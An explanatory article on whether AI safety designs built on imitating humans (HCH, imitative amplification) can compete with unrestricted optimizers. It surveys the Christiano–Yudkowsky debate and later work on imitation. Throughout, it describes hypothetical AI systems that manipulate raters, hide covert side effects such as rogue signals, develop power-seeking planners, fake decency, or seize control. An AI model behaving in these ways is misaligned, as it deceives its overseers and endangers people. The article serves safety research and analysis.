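# Competitiveness objections to AI safety designs based on human imitation

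## Imitation-based safety designs and what it means for them to be competitive

Some proposals for making advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe involve training a system to do only what a trusted person, or a large organization of such people, would do. If the imitation is accurate, the system should be about as safe as the people it imitates. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano developed the best-known designs of this kind from 2016 onwards. People who raise the competitiveness objection accept, at least for the sake of argument, that these designs could be safe, but question whether they would be useful. A system limited to imitating people may be less capable, more expensive or available later than one trained without that limit, and in that case it would not protect anyone from the systems that other people build.

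### Copying moves and winning games

The board game Go shows the difference between the two kinds of training at issue. A developer who wants a program that plays well can collect the games of strong players, show the program each position, and adjust it until it predicts the move the expert chose. A brilliant move that no expert would have played counts as an error. This is imitation learning, which trains a system to predict and reproduce what a demonstrator does, with no reward for results. Alternatively, the developer can have the program play games and make the choices that led to wins more likely. This is reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to produce whatever earns a high score, whether or not a person would have done it.

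*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, compares learning by self-play with learning by imitating humans. Their program AlphaGo Zero started from random play, knew only the rules, and learned by playing against itself. They also trained a second neural network, with the same architecture, to predict the moves in a database of expert games. The imitator was stronger at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero beat it within 24 hours of training. After three days and 4.9 million games against itself, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. It had also come to prefer some corner sequences that were new to human players. DeepMind (2017), which built the program, attributed its strength to its being "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

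RL suits Go because the rules determine who has won. No such rule exists for economic policy or the security of a large computer network. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that developers facing such tasks tend to reward a measurable proxy, such as users' reported satisfaction. A system that maximizes reported satisfaction may learn to manipulate the users. The freedom to depart from human behaviour, which let AlphaGo Zero find better corner sequences, would also let such a system discover this manipulation. Imitation learning removes that freedom. Below, "unrestricted optimizer" means a system that its builders train for results by any method that works, without requiring it to stay close to human behaviour.

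### Three designs that copy people

The simplest design is direct imitation of one person. A developer records how a good personal assistant handles email, schedules and bookings, then trains a model to do the same. The model cannot find a better way to manage a schedule than the assistant would have found, but it works much faster, and the developer can run many copies at once.

HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", is an idealized process that Christiano described in January 2016. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the main critic discussed below, suggested the recursive acronym. In HCH, a man named Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers each one exactly as Hugh would if he had access to the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a perfect copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Together they form an enormous tree of people, each handling a small piece of the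 original question. Nobody could run HCH, but it is useful as a target, a precise statement of what one person's judgment would amount to with unlimited help from copies of that person.

Imitative amplification is a training procedure that aims at HCH. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, defines it using a model M, a human H, and Amp(M), the composite system in which H answers a question with M available to consult. The procedure repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M), which itself improves as M improves. Perfect training would converge to M = Amp(M), where H consulting the model gives the same answers as the model alone. This fixed point is HCH. Reaching it would take unlimited data, an infinitely large model and endless training time, so any real system can only approximate it.

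In direct imitation, the model copies an individual whom the developer can watch at work. In imitative amplification, from the second round on, the model copies a team that includes earlier copies, and no human has ever displayed the behaviour it learns. Each of those rounds has to preserve whatever assurance the design offers.

### Two rounds of amplification and distillation

In each round, amplification combines copies of a weaker agent, usually with a human, into a more capable system that is meant to stay aligned, that is, to keep trying to do what its overseers want. Distillation then trains one fast model to reproduce what the slower combined system does.

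Christiano and his co-authors mention the question of what the largest risks would be in implementing a hundred-page design document. Suppose H is an engineer who can look at only one page at a time.

In the first round M gives random answers, so its help is useless and Amp(M) is just the engineer working alone. The developer asks page-sized questions, such as whether page 40 names a backup for the cooling pump. The engineer answers many of them, and the developer trains M to predict the answers. M can now answer questions about a page roughly as the engineer would, in a fraction of the time.

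In the second round, the developer asks a question about a chapter: could the cooling system fail without the operators noticing? In the amplification step, the engineer splits this into page-sized questions, sends each to a copy of M, and writes a conclusion based on the answers. Neither a single copy of M nor the engineer working from one page could have produced that conclusion. In the distillation step, the developer gathers many pairs of chapter questions and conclusions and trains M to go straight from one to the other, without the sub-questions. Because M can now answer chapter-sized questions in one step, the engineer can use it to take on the whole document in a third round.

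The imitated team grows quickly. If the engineer asks k sub-questions each time, the first round copies one person and the second copies 1 + k. After n rounds, the model stands in for 1 + k + k² + … + kⁿ⁻¹ people. With ten sub-questions per question, that gives 1, 11 and 111 people for the first three rounds, and 111,111 for the sixth. Christiano and colleagues are describing this growth when they write that the trained agent approximates "an exponentially large team" of copies of H, if all goes well.

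In their implementation, answering, recording and training all run in parallel, so the rounds overlap and the model is trained toward a target that keeps moving slightly ahead of it. They also train a second model to predict how H splits questions and combines answers, so that H does not have to work through every example. The finished model does not have to work through a tree internally. It may learn shortcuts that treat the problem as a whole, which its designers welcome because solving a problem in isolated pieces is often inefficient.

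AlphaGo Zero follows the same cycle. A slow search through possible moves improves on the network's first guess, and the network then learns to predict what the search will find. But AlphaGo Zero also learns from who won the game. Imitative amplification has no such outside check, so its only standard for a good answer is implicit in how the human divides questions and combines the replies. OpenAI said it hoped the process would produce a fully automated system that solves highly composite tasks despite starting with no direct training signal for them.

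### What counts as competitive

A safety design is competitive if it loses little capability and takes little extra money or time compared with the best system anyone could build without it. Researchers often call this difference the alignment tax. A design can be safe without being competitive. Christiano remarked in February 2017 that avoiding unsafe AI is easy because one can build a spreadsheet instead. Similarly, an HCH tree of people instructed to answer only sums would be perfectly safe but useless.

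Christiano wrote that, ideally, a safe system would be as efficient and capable as the best AI that people could build by any means. It would need no extra engineering for each new domain and not much more data or computation, and its safety methods would not rule out any technique. He also gave a more exact criterion, based on the ratio A/R. R is the total resources that go into a system, and A is the part of R used for alignment research and for the extra resources needed to run it safely. The design succeeds if A/R falls towards zero as systems become more powerful, even if A keeps growing. For example, if a hypothetical project's safety spending rose from $10 million of a $100 million budget to $20 million of a $1 billion budget, A/R would fall from 10 per cent to 2 per cent, which is the right direction. A project that spent 10 per cent on safety at every scale would not meet the criterion.

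Christiano gave two reasons for setting such a strict standard. First, researchers can deceive themselves about how uncompetitive a design is. They can easily see that it is uncompetitive, for example because it forbids some technique, but it is very hard to see by how much, and researchers who allow themselves a modest handicap will tend to underestimate it. This warning applies to designs that forbid RL. Second, nobody can adopt an uncompetitive method alone. Unless others also agree to hold back, whoever accepts the largest risk of catastrophe will build the most efficient systems. Christiano expected society to accept some loss of efficiency for safety, but a larger loss makes agreement harder to reach, and he wanted researchers to make it as easy as they could. He also acknowledged that the standard might be impossible to meet.

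Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), found the concept unclear and divided it into training competitiveness and performance competitiveness. A training method is competitive if a team with a reasonable lead over its rivals could use it without losing the whole lead. Performance competitiveness means that the finished system would do the jobs people want advanced AI for. The training requirement is more forgiving than Christiano's criterion, because a team two years ahead could lose one of those years to a safer method and still meet it.

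A design can be competitive on cost but not on what the resulting system can do. In what Hubinger calls microscope AI, developers train a network purely to predict some body of data, then use interpretability tools to learn what it has discovered, and leave all decisions to people. In 2020, training strong predictors already seemed affordable to him, though he was less sure about the cost of interpreting them. Microscope AI might help a chief executive who makes a few large decisions a year, but it cannot take over the countless small decisions for which hiring a person costs too much, or control a robot's hand.

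Debate, by contrast, can in theory produce extremely capable systems but is hard to train. Two copies of a model argue before a human judge, and training rewards the winner. If the rules allow cross-examination, arbitrarily strong debaters can convince a judge with limited computing power of the right answer to any problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in exponential time. But because a human has to judge, the model gets far fewer practice rounds than a program that plays Go against itself. Hubinger notes that a model trained to predict the judge could make more rounds possible, but might create new problems.

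He left open whether imitative amplification would be competitive in either training or performance. Its training competitiveness depends on whether a model can learn fast enough by imitating human language, which he thought likely for intellectual work and unlikely for fine motor control. Its performance competitiveness depends on how capable HCH is. If some hard problems can be solved only by flashes of insight that a tree of people cannot reproduce, the finished system will not solve them.

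Christiano and colleagues measured the overhead of their version of the procedure on five toy problems, one of which was finding the distance between two points in a network of 64. A fixed algorithm stood in for the human. Compared with a model trained directly on correct answers, theirs needed modestly more training steps and about twice the computation per question. But it needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, while the other model needed tens of millions of solved problems. A steady doubling does not shrink towards zero, so it would conflict with Christiano's strict criterion, though a team with a decent lead could probably tolerate it. The figure has little bearing on the larger dispute, because the rival in the experiment was also trained to reproduce given answers, and the objection concerns rivals trained for results. Christiano and colleagues add that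 the tests do not show whether people can break up real problems in this way.

### The objection in four steps

With these terms in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. The safety guarantee holds only while the system's behaviour stays within what the imitated people would do.
2. That limit makes the system weaker, costlier or later than an unrestricted optimizer.
3. The builders of unrestricted optimizers will not wait.
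4. So the design does not protect anyone, even if it is safe.

The first premise matters because it rules out an obvious fix for an imitator that is too weak, which is to add some training for results. People trust an exact imitation because it has whatever properties the person has. Once the system does things that no person would have done, its resemblance to the person is no longer a reason to trust it.

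Any one of the three handicaps in the second premise is enough to make a design uncompetitive. A weaker system fails on performance, while one that is more expensive or arrives later fails on training, and may do so even if the finished system would have been excellent.

The third premise concerns people and institutions, and some builders have made their intentions clear. David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero work, later founded Ineffable Intelligence. Sequoia Capital, an investor in the company, writes in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence* that it is scaling up RL with no human data, hoping to build agents that reason in non-human ways about problems nobody yet knows how to solve.

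The conclusion depends on what a safe system is for. Hubinger lists several ways a safe system could lower the risk from all other AI systems. It could show how to build safe AI, help with further alignment research, or give its owners a lead large enough to act on. Each requires the system to be capable enough and built early enough.

No single author put the argument together in this form, though Christiano himself supplied pieces of it. When he introduced HCH in 2016, he guessed that a workable version built on a predictor would probably fail to match the predictor's full abilities, and his 2017 essay contains the third premise in almost the same form. Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, stated the argument most sharply in March 2018, in a long critique of Christiano's programme. Christiano replied point by point. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be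 trustworthy, and said this was why the work still excited him. But he objected that only an extremely powerful AI could learn to imitate a person so exactly, so there might be a dangerous delay between the first AI capable of doing great harm and the first one capable of the imitation.

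## What exact imitation guarantees and what inexact imitation loses

### The case for an exact copy

Yudkowsky said he would be fairly comfortable giving control of the future to Christiano or the researcher Carl Shulman, because he expected that they would later hand it back. He would trust an exact imitation of either just as much. Making one would not require defining good character or finding out how it works in the brain, because copying all of a person's behaviour would also copy their character.

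Training a system to win Christiano's approval gives no such assurance, because it may learn to manipulate him, like the system rewarded for users' reported satisfaction. Yudkowsky expected a system much cleverer than its judges to manipulate them by default. A copy of Christiano does what he would have done and is not trained to raise an approval rate.

Christiano makes the case for imitation in *Against mimicry*, an essay from his AI control blog hosted on Arbital. He argues that a "copycat", a system that imitates its user, will not plan to take over the world unless the user would do so in its place. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for a rival approach, also accepts that an agent that imitates aligned human behaviour well enough should itself be aligned.

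How safe an imitation is depends largely on whom the developer copies. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that language models learn from the writing of a vast range of people, and a prompt can evoke any of those characters, including some who would deceive others to protect themselves. Copying one carefully chosen person avoids part of this problem, but that person's good character would also have to survive strange conditions, such as working as one clerk in an enormous bureaucracy of copies.

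### The X-and-only-X problem

Exact imitation would avoid what Yudkowsky calls the X-and-only-X problem, in which a developer can easily test whether an output has property X but wants an output that the system optimized for X and nothing else. In his example, a developer wants a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. The developer can run each candidate on thousands of scrambled cubes and score it on how often it succeeds and how few moves it needs. An AI trained on that score might write an excellent solver that also manipulates the computer's memory to send out mobile-phone signals. The signals would not change the score because the program would still solve the cubes just as well.

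The developer could add a test for phone signals, but would have to anticipate them and every other hidden effect Y. A reward that reflected everything people value would also penalize the signals, if whatever calculated the reward could detect them.

Even a perfect test of X does not solve the problem. *Optimization, speculations on the X and only X problem*, a later attempt at a definition, uses the example of a mathematical proof. A computer can check that every step is valid, but a valid proof might also contain the code of a harmful program, written to exploit some flaw in the machines or people that read it. The first valid proof in alphabetical order should be safe, because that rule leaves no room for another purpose. A proof that some system picked from a million valid ones to advance its own goal would not be safe. The proposed definition therefore looks at how a system chooses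 among outputs that score well on X. If an arbitrary program explains those choices better than the pursuit of some Y does, the system optimizes for X only. Applying this definition requires knowing something about the system that produced the proof, because the proof alone does not show how it was chosen.

The problem also affects competitiveness. A team that cares only about X can turn its test into a reward and start training at once, while a team that wants to exclude every hidden Y cannot write such a reward and has to solve new problems first. Yudkowsky thought such difficulties could easily add up to two extra years of development. With an exact imitation, nobody would need to list the Ys, because a copy of a programmer who would not hide a transmitter in a cube solver would not hide one either.

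Christiano accepted the problem but corrected the account of how it arises. As he uses the terms, RL optimizes the agent only for X, since the training does not reward phone signals. But a search for agents that do well on X may find one that pursues Y for its own sake. For instance, an agent that aims to contact other machines might solve cubes just as well as one that does not, and its actions would then serve both X and Y. On this account, a better test of X would not remove the danger, because the unwanted goal is the agent's and is not part of the reward. Training for imitation might also produce such an agent.

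### Three kinds of inexact copy

Christiano did not think exact imitation was plausible. He planned to deal with hidden effects mainly through informed oversight, in which a more capable overseer examines the reasoning of the system it is training. Yudkowsky therefore asked how quickly the guarantee weakens as the imitation becomes less accurate, and answered that this depends on the kind of error.

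One kind of inexact copy produces outputs that are numerically close to the person's. Yudkowsky expected such a copy to lose the guarantee very quickly if something intelligent was choosing the errors. For example, a payment order with a few wrong digits in the account number is very close to the genuine one by this measure, but it sends the money to someone else.

An imperfect copy might behave exactly like Christiano with an IQ five points lower. Yudkowsky thought most of the guarantee would survive if the developer knew for certain that this was the only difference. A slightly duller Christiano might write a slower cube solver, but he still wouldn't hide a transmitter in it. Christiano wants imitations that can be much less intelligent than the original without becoming less aligned, and he relies on amplification to make up for the lost ability. It is hard to know that a real model has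 lost only intelligence, because counting its prediction errors does not distinguish lost intelligence from lost honesty.

The copy might instead pass a Turing test, meaning that a human judge cannot tell it from a person. Yudkowsky thought this standard preserved none of the guarantee, even though it sounds like the most demanding one. Passing shows only that the copy has no differences a judge would notice, and the hidden transmitter is dangerous because a judge would not notice it.

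Small errors can also lead to larger ones. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, review earlier results on imitators that learn by watching. If such an imitator errs at a rate ε in the situations where the demonstrator usually works, its errors over a task of T actions can reach T²ε, so a task ten times as long has an error bound a hundred times as large. The bound grows this fast because a mistake can take the imitator into situations that the demonstrator never entered, where the training data are little help. Better training methods reduce the bound to Tε in tasks that allow recovery from mistakes.

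### A robot that learns to fail

In *Against mimicry*, Christiano shows that an imitator can go wrong even when it has no hidden goal and has learned everything it can about the demonstrator. In his example, a person is teaching a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95 per cent of trials, and the pile collapses in the rest. The robot cannot move that fast, but it can stack the blocks in ten seconds or drop them in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures. Which should it do if its task is to imitate the person as closely as possible?

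There are three possible outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack and a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot fails with probability f, its own are 0, 1 − f and f. The usual measure of the gap between two such distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. To calculate the divergence of the robot from the person, one takes each thing the robot does, finds the logarithm of how much likelier the robot is to do it than the person, and averages over the robot's behaviour:

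KL(robot‖person) = (1 − f) ln((1 − f)/0) + f ln(f/0.05)

If the robot ever stacks slowly, the first term is infinite, because the person never does that. If it drops the blocks every time, the first term is zero and the second is ln(1/0.05) = ln 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), so by this measure that robot is the closest imitation.

Reversing the roles does not help, because KL(person‖robot) is infinite whatever the value of f. It averages over what the person does, so it contains the term 0.95 ln(0.95/0), and a robot that always succeeds gets the same score as one that always fails. The total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities, is finite but hardly more useful, because it equals 0.95 for every failure rate from 5 to 100 per cent. As the failure rate falls below 5 per cent, the distance rises, reaching its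 maximum of 1 for a robot that never fails.

| Robot's failure rate | KL(robot‖person) | KL(person‖robot) | Jensen–Shannon divergence | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | infinite | infinite | 0.693 | 1.00 |
| 5% | infinite | infinite | 0.658 | 0.95 |
| 50% | infinite | infinite | 0.609 | 0.95 |
| 100% | 3.00 | infinite | 0.593 | 0.95 |

The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each distribution with the average of the two. It reflects how easily an ideal judge could tell the robot from the person, and it is also lowest when the robot always fails.

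These measures correspond to methods that engineers use. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury et al., 2019) shows that behaviour cloning, which trains a model to predict the expert's actions, minimizes KL(expert‖learner). Generative adversarial imitation learning, in which a second network is trained to distinguish the learner from the expert, minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence. The paper links total variation to DAgger, in which the expert says what to do in the situations that the learner reaches. None of the three would single out the robot that people want, which stacks the blocks slowly and reliably.

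A developer could avoid this problem by treating fast and slow stacks as the same outcome. The robot could then match the person perfectly by stacking slowly in 95 per cent of trials and failing in the rest. But somebody has to decide that speed does not matter, which is much easier for toy blocks than for legal advice or computer code. A hidden Y could also go unnoticed in any difference the developer chooses to ignore.

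Behaviour cloning has another weakness when the learner can do everything the expert does. It heavily penalizes a learner that never does something the expert does, but has no explicit penalty for doing things the expert never does. Ke and colleagues illustrate this with drivers who avoid a tree by steering left half the time and right the other half. If the learner can only choose one central steering angle with a fixed spread around it, the best fit is in the middle, and the learner often drives into the tree. KL(learner‖expert) would lead it to pick one side, so that divergence is safer here, even though it fails for the block-stacking robot.

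The asymmetry matters most for rare, serious acts. Suppose a person never deletes a security log, and an imitator deletes it once in every hundred cases but otherwise matches the person perfectly. KL(person‖imitator) is then only ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats, but KL(imitator‖person) is infinite. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, note that good prediction reliably keeps only the first of these small. They add that in an unfamiliar situation, a careful predictor would keep some probability on acts its demonstrator would never perform, because it has not seen enough to rule them out.

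### Why Christiano falls back on maximization

Christiano concludes that an imitator that cannot match its user is not guaranteed to do only what the user would do. People would not want that guarantee, because if a robot cannot stack blocks as fast as a person, they would like it to stack them slowly, even though the person never does. The robot's actual behavior depends on how its training handles an objective it cannot meet.

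Christiano therefore considers it sensible to have the system maximize something, even when the aim is to imitate. It could infer what the person is trying to achieve and pursue that, or maximize a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. A rater would presumably score a slow, successful stack above a collapsed pile, which solves the robot's problem. But a system might score well without doing what was intended. He recognizes that maximization has its own dangers, and he thinks it worth spending time on repairs to direct imitation.

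One repair, which Christiano describes in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, is to have the person do the task in a way that the machine can copy. An evaluator tries to tell their attempts apart, and each tries to pass for the other, but the person must always complete the task. In the block-stacking example, the person would slow down to ten seconds, and the robot could then learn to stack. But this limits the pair to what both can do in a similar way. If the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine does not learn to move at all. Christiano acknowledges that the abilities they share may be much weaker than those of either party and would need a further process to build them up, so the repair makes the method safer but less competitive.

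Michael Cohen, a researcher who has since become the main defender of imitation on safety grounds, was less troubled by the blocks. In the online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?*, he agreed that an imitator with too little data or a poor learning method could fail in this way, but argued that a good predictor would still learn as much of the person's behavior as it could. He saw the complaint that people really want the task done as a wish for a different kind of safe general AI. This reply is more convincing for written work than for robots, because a language model can produce any sentence that a person can type. The model may still be unable to work out which sentence the person would type, for example when the next line depends on a long calculation. It will then spread its guesses over plausible lines, few of which the person would have written.

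### Would an imperfect imitator be dangerous?

An imitator can make many mistakes without threatening humanity, and Cohen and Hutter (2025) build their case on this in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They argue that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few who did would then accept human extinction. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be an obviously terrible imitation of any human. Advanced imitation learners will probably imitate people well, so they will probably not do this. In effect, Cohen and Hutter reject Yudkowsky's standard of exactness, because their argument only requires the copy to avoid errors this large.

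The part of this argument that rests on history is weak. No one has controlled all of humanity because no one has been able to, so history is little evidence of who would do so given the chance. Many people want wealth and power, and there are no data on how they behave when nobody can stop them. An imitator that thinks much faster than a person and runs in a million copies might be in that position. Participants in *Just Imitate Humans?* raised the similar concern that people, and therefore their imitations, may not be safe in extreme circumstances. It is still very plausible that few people would choose extinction, since nearly everyone has family and friends they want to keep alive, but this doesn't rule out tyranny.

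A defender could reply that imitators would be about as powerful as people and gain influence gradually, and that many other imitators would keep them in check. That may be true, but the systems would then be safe largely because they are weak, and the defender would have conceded the second premise of the competitiveness objection.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments that an imitator would be dangerous. The one closest to Christiano's correction comes from David Krueger's *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger argues that people make decisions partly by planning, so a model that imitates their decisions well should contain something like a planner. Training is unlikely to reproduce the person's planner exactly. A person may plan only a few weeks ahead and stop once the result is good enough, while the model may learn to plan without those limits. Such a planner could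 seek power or resources as a means to its ends, even though the developer had asked only for imitation. Krueger was unsure how serious the problem was and allowed that the errors might be harmless.

Cohen and Hutter present the argument as one about simplicity. "Achieve this goal as well as possible" is a shorter description than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner that favours simple explanations may settle on the shorter one. They reply that the learner has to explain all of its data. People are plainly not planning optimally in most of the data, so the learner would need one rule for those cases and another for the few in which they seem to be. That is more complicated than assuming human planning throughout. They also object that the argument uses two different ideas of competence. People sometimes do careful, high-quality work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper,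 but nobody has ever seized control of the world to make sure the paper was good. Data on careful human work are therefore evidence against the dangerous kind of planner as an explanation.

Krueger had called an earlier version of this reply "a very good argument" in *Just Imitate Humans?*, but he was not fully persuaded. Cohen was thinking of an ideal predictor that weighs every hypothesis and discards those that do not fit, while Krueger was thinking of neural networks, which he pictured as learning through a series of sudden insights. A network might discover planning in general before it learned the limits and shortcuts of human planning, and the period in between would be dangerous because the network would contain a planner that was not yet human-like. Cohen and Hutter's reply concerns the finished model, so it does not fully answer this objection. A developer could limit the danger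 by using the model only after it had learned the human limits, but would need some way to tell when it had.

Yudkowsky argued in 2023 that a system that can simulate a person reasoning from ends to means must contain that ability itself. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planner takes in a goal, a set of possible actions and a model of their effects, and produces a plan. If it works out which emails would get a factory to make computers, no computers are made until something sends the emails. An imitator would run such a planner to predict what a person will type, and Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show that it would carry out the plan. This is a good answer to the claim that planning ability is dangerous in itself. It has less force against Krueger, because in his scenario the faulty planner determines the predictions that the developer acts on.

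All of these worries concern cases where the imitator wrongly predicts what the person would do, and one way to deal with them is to have the imitator ask the person when it is uncertain. In 2021 Cohen and colleagues designed an imitator that keeps a set of plausible models of its demonstrator and takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of those models assigns to it. If two models assign an action probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2, for example, the imitator takes it with probability 0.2. Where the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator hands the decision to the demonstrator. Cohen and colleagues proved that if an event would be unlikely with the demonstrator in charge, its probability under the imitator is bounded, and that requests for help become rare over time.

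A test of the idea simulated a human travel adviser who recommends restaurants to three clients. The clients leave if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 time steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run and no client left. Since clients needed a recommendation in roughly three steps out of eight, the human adviser had to make about 4 per cent of the recommendations.

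This guarantee requires the true demonstrator to be among the models that the imitator considers from the start, though the copy need not be exact. That was easy to arrange for the travel adviser, because one of about half a million simple models described the adviser exactly. For a real person the calculation is intractable, and in 2024 Cohen and colleagues still described an efficient approximation as an open problem. A person also has to remain available to answer, a burden that the builder of an unrestricted optimizer avoids.

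## Whether imitating people is harder than outperforming them, and how much delay is affordable

Having a human adviser make 4 per cent of the recommendations is a small competitive disadvantage. The delay that Yudkowsky feared in 2018 would be a much larger one. He expected it because he thought copying a person exactly is harder for a machine than outperforming one.

### Shuusaku and the pocket calculator

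One of his examples was Shuusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese master of Go. A program can beat Shuusaku just by finding good moves, but to play so like him that a scholar cannot tell the difference, it has to reproduce his moves, including his habits and mistakes. AlphaGo Zero's record is consistent with this, since it beat a program trained to imitate expert play but predicted experts' moves less well than that program did.

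Yudkowsky's other example was a pocket calculator. A person is much smarter than a calculator but cannot pass for one without pencil and paper, because an imitator needs all the abilities of the thing it imitates. He concluded that an AI able to pass a strict Turing test would probably be smarter than any human on Earth, since it would need every human ability that could come up during the test and would also have abilities of its own.

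The calculator example supports only the claim that imitation takes extra ability when the imitator works differently from the original and has to reproduce by a roundabout method what the original does directly. A second calculator of the same model imitates the first perfectly without being more capable. Neural networks differ greatly from brains, so the argument does apply to them, but how much extra ability they need depends on how closely their internal methods come to resemble human ones.

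Christiano did not count on perfect imitation either, so he and Yudkowsky disagreed about what followed from that. Besides the delay, Yudkowsky objected that the developer would need an extremely powerful AI to do the imitating before having any reason to trust it. Imitative amplification could not supply that AI, because it needs a good imitator to begin with.

Yudkowsky considered several solutions and found none satisfactory. The developer could keep the powerful system in strict isolation, but it would then have to learn from whatever examples it received and could not ask a person questions. An earlier alignment method might make the system trustworthy, but that method could presumably align a powerful AI directly, making imitation unnecessary. A weaker AI could make a rougher copy, but this would give up some protection against hidden effects. Yudkowsky also doubted that accepting rougher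 copies would greatly reduce how capable the AI had to be. He thought that even copying people with an IQ of 90, who would think for only one day and stay decent inside a strange bureaucracy, would take an AI able to understand systems about as complex as those people, and that such an AI could hide a good deal from its makers.

Christiano's plan is to start with copies of people that are much less intelligent than the originals, then amplify them. If training can keep those copies from harmful optimization, the developer would not have to start with a powerful AI that nobody trusts. The plan does little about the delay, since a project that starts with weak imitators still has to catch up.

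### Predicting a text and writing one

In 2022 Yudkowsky added that human words reveal only part of human thought, and that no dataset can contain the rest. A published proof, for instance, leaves out most of the false starts and the sense of which approach looked promising. He thought it hard and probably impossible to train a powerful system entirely on such material, unless the system became powerful enough to contain "inner intelligences figuring out the humans", at which point it would no longer work by imitating human thought. When others asked what he meant, he agreed that imitation could produce powerful systems but objected to it as a safety plan.

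In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky (2023) extended the point to the language models of the day, which developers trained mainly to predict the next word of existing text. Suppose a web page lists products of two primes, each followed by its factors, and one line reads "3233, 53, 61". The writer chose 53 and 61 and multiplied them. A model reading from left to right gets 3233 first and has to factorize it to predict what comes next. This is easy with small primes, but with primes hundreds of digits long it may be beyond any existing computer, even though the writer still only has to multiply two numbers.

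Ordinary text also contains results that took a long time to obtain. The results section of a scientific paper reports what happened in a laboratory, and a news story reports events that perhaps nobody could have foreseen. A person may spend an hour on a verse that the model has to predict word by word, with a fixed amount of computation for each word. Mistakes can also be harder to predict than to make, since predicting which wrong date a particular person will give requires detailed knowledge of that person.

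Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that this training task is harder than being a human. Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, objected that brains also predict their sensory inputs, as when a physicist analyses particle collisions, and that doing this perfectly would be just as unlimited a task. What a system learns depends on its resources, and a system with limited resources would waste them by trying to guess somebody's random errors. For systematic errors, the method that takes the least computation is often to reproduce the process that caused them, which makes the predictor more like the person.

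In the discussion below *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky said he had not meant to compare perfect performance at the two tasks. He was answering people who thought that a model trained on human text could have no reason to learn anything humans cannot do. Read this way, the argument is sound, but it does not establish how much superhuman ability a real model will acquire. Christiano illustrated this with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which each player sees the opponent's move in advance, but encrypted. Perfect play requires breaking the code, but a program can ignore the code and win a third of its games without doing anything hard.

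If Yudkowsky is right, the computation needed to imitate people is a problem for competitiveness even when a system is able to imitate them. The commenter titotal compared Stockfish, a leading chess program, with a future language model trained only on human games. The language model would use its computation to model Magnus Carlsen's psychology, while Stockfish uses its computation to find good moves.

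### The actress and her character

Yudkowsky compares a model that has learned to predict a person with an actress playing that person. She performs the errors she correctly predicts the character will make, but this doesn't make her as error-prone as the character. Later discussions use the term "alien actress" for a mind quite unlike ours that is good enough at human roles to pass for human. A developer who uses such a mind has to build its full intelligence but gets work only at the level of the person it imitates. The model may also be imitating that person's decency without sharing it.

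*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (Davis, 2024) presents both sides of this analogy in a dialogue between a pessimist, Doomimir, and an optimist, Simplicia. Doomimir says that predicting nice people does not make a system nice, just as predicting the conversation in a bar does not make anyone drunk. Simplicia replies that what the actress is like inside does not matter for safety, as long as she behaves nicely and never leaves her role. She also points to experiments in which small networks were trained on some of the sums in clock arithmetic, where 9 plus 5 is 2. The networks learned to place the numbers on a circle, and this method gave correct answers to sums they had not seen, so learning to predict the answers meant learning to do the arithmetic.

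Doomimir answers that good character, unlike arithmetic, does not have one consistent solution. A game-playing agent was trained on levels where a coin was always at the right-hand edge, and it learned to go right instead of going to the coin. Simplicia notes that moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. Doomimir replies that the developer has to think of moving the coin, and has to do so in advance if the system is sufficiently powerful.

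Simplicia then asks what the analogy predicts about real models, and he declines to promise a test that people would survive. A con man who repays $5 may be hoping to borrow more. That is a fair warning about trust, but it leaves little evidence for the analogy. The analogy shows that a very different mind could perform perfectly, and Simplicia accepts this. Whether training on human text tends to produce such a mind depends on how networks learn.

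### Where the useful thinking happens

Christiano reframed this as the question of whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what a person would say, or by predicting it. In the first case, optimization is upstream of imitation, because the model reasons in its own way and uses the result to predict the person's next words. In the second, optimization is downstream, because the model reproduces the steps a person would write, and those steps solve the problem for the same reason they work for people.

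He proposed a comparison that anyone could run, in which a model first predicts the outcome of a news story directly and then predicts what a person would write when reasoning step by step about the outcome. If the written reasoning gives better forecasts, some of the model's ability comes from copying human steps. He expected each method to do better in some respects, because models have a great deal of unspoken knowledge that people lack, but he thought imitating human steps was more useful for most economically important work.

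In the 2022 discussion he had already said that existing language models strongly appeared to work this way, and that it was much easier to get them to solve a problem by having them imitate a person solving it than by writing a text whose next word could be predicted only from the solution. He accepted that a perfect predictor would do its own reasoning first and gain almost nothing from reproducing human steps. But he expected AI to transform the world long before predictors reached that limit, and thought Yudkowsky had given little argument about when the change would come.

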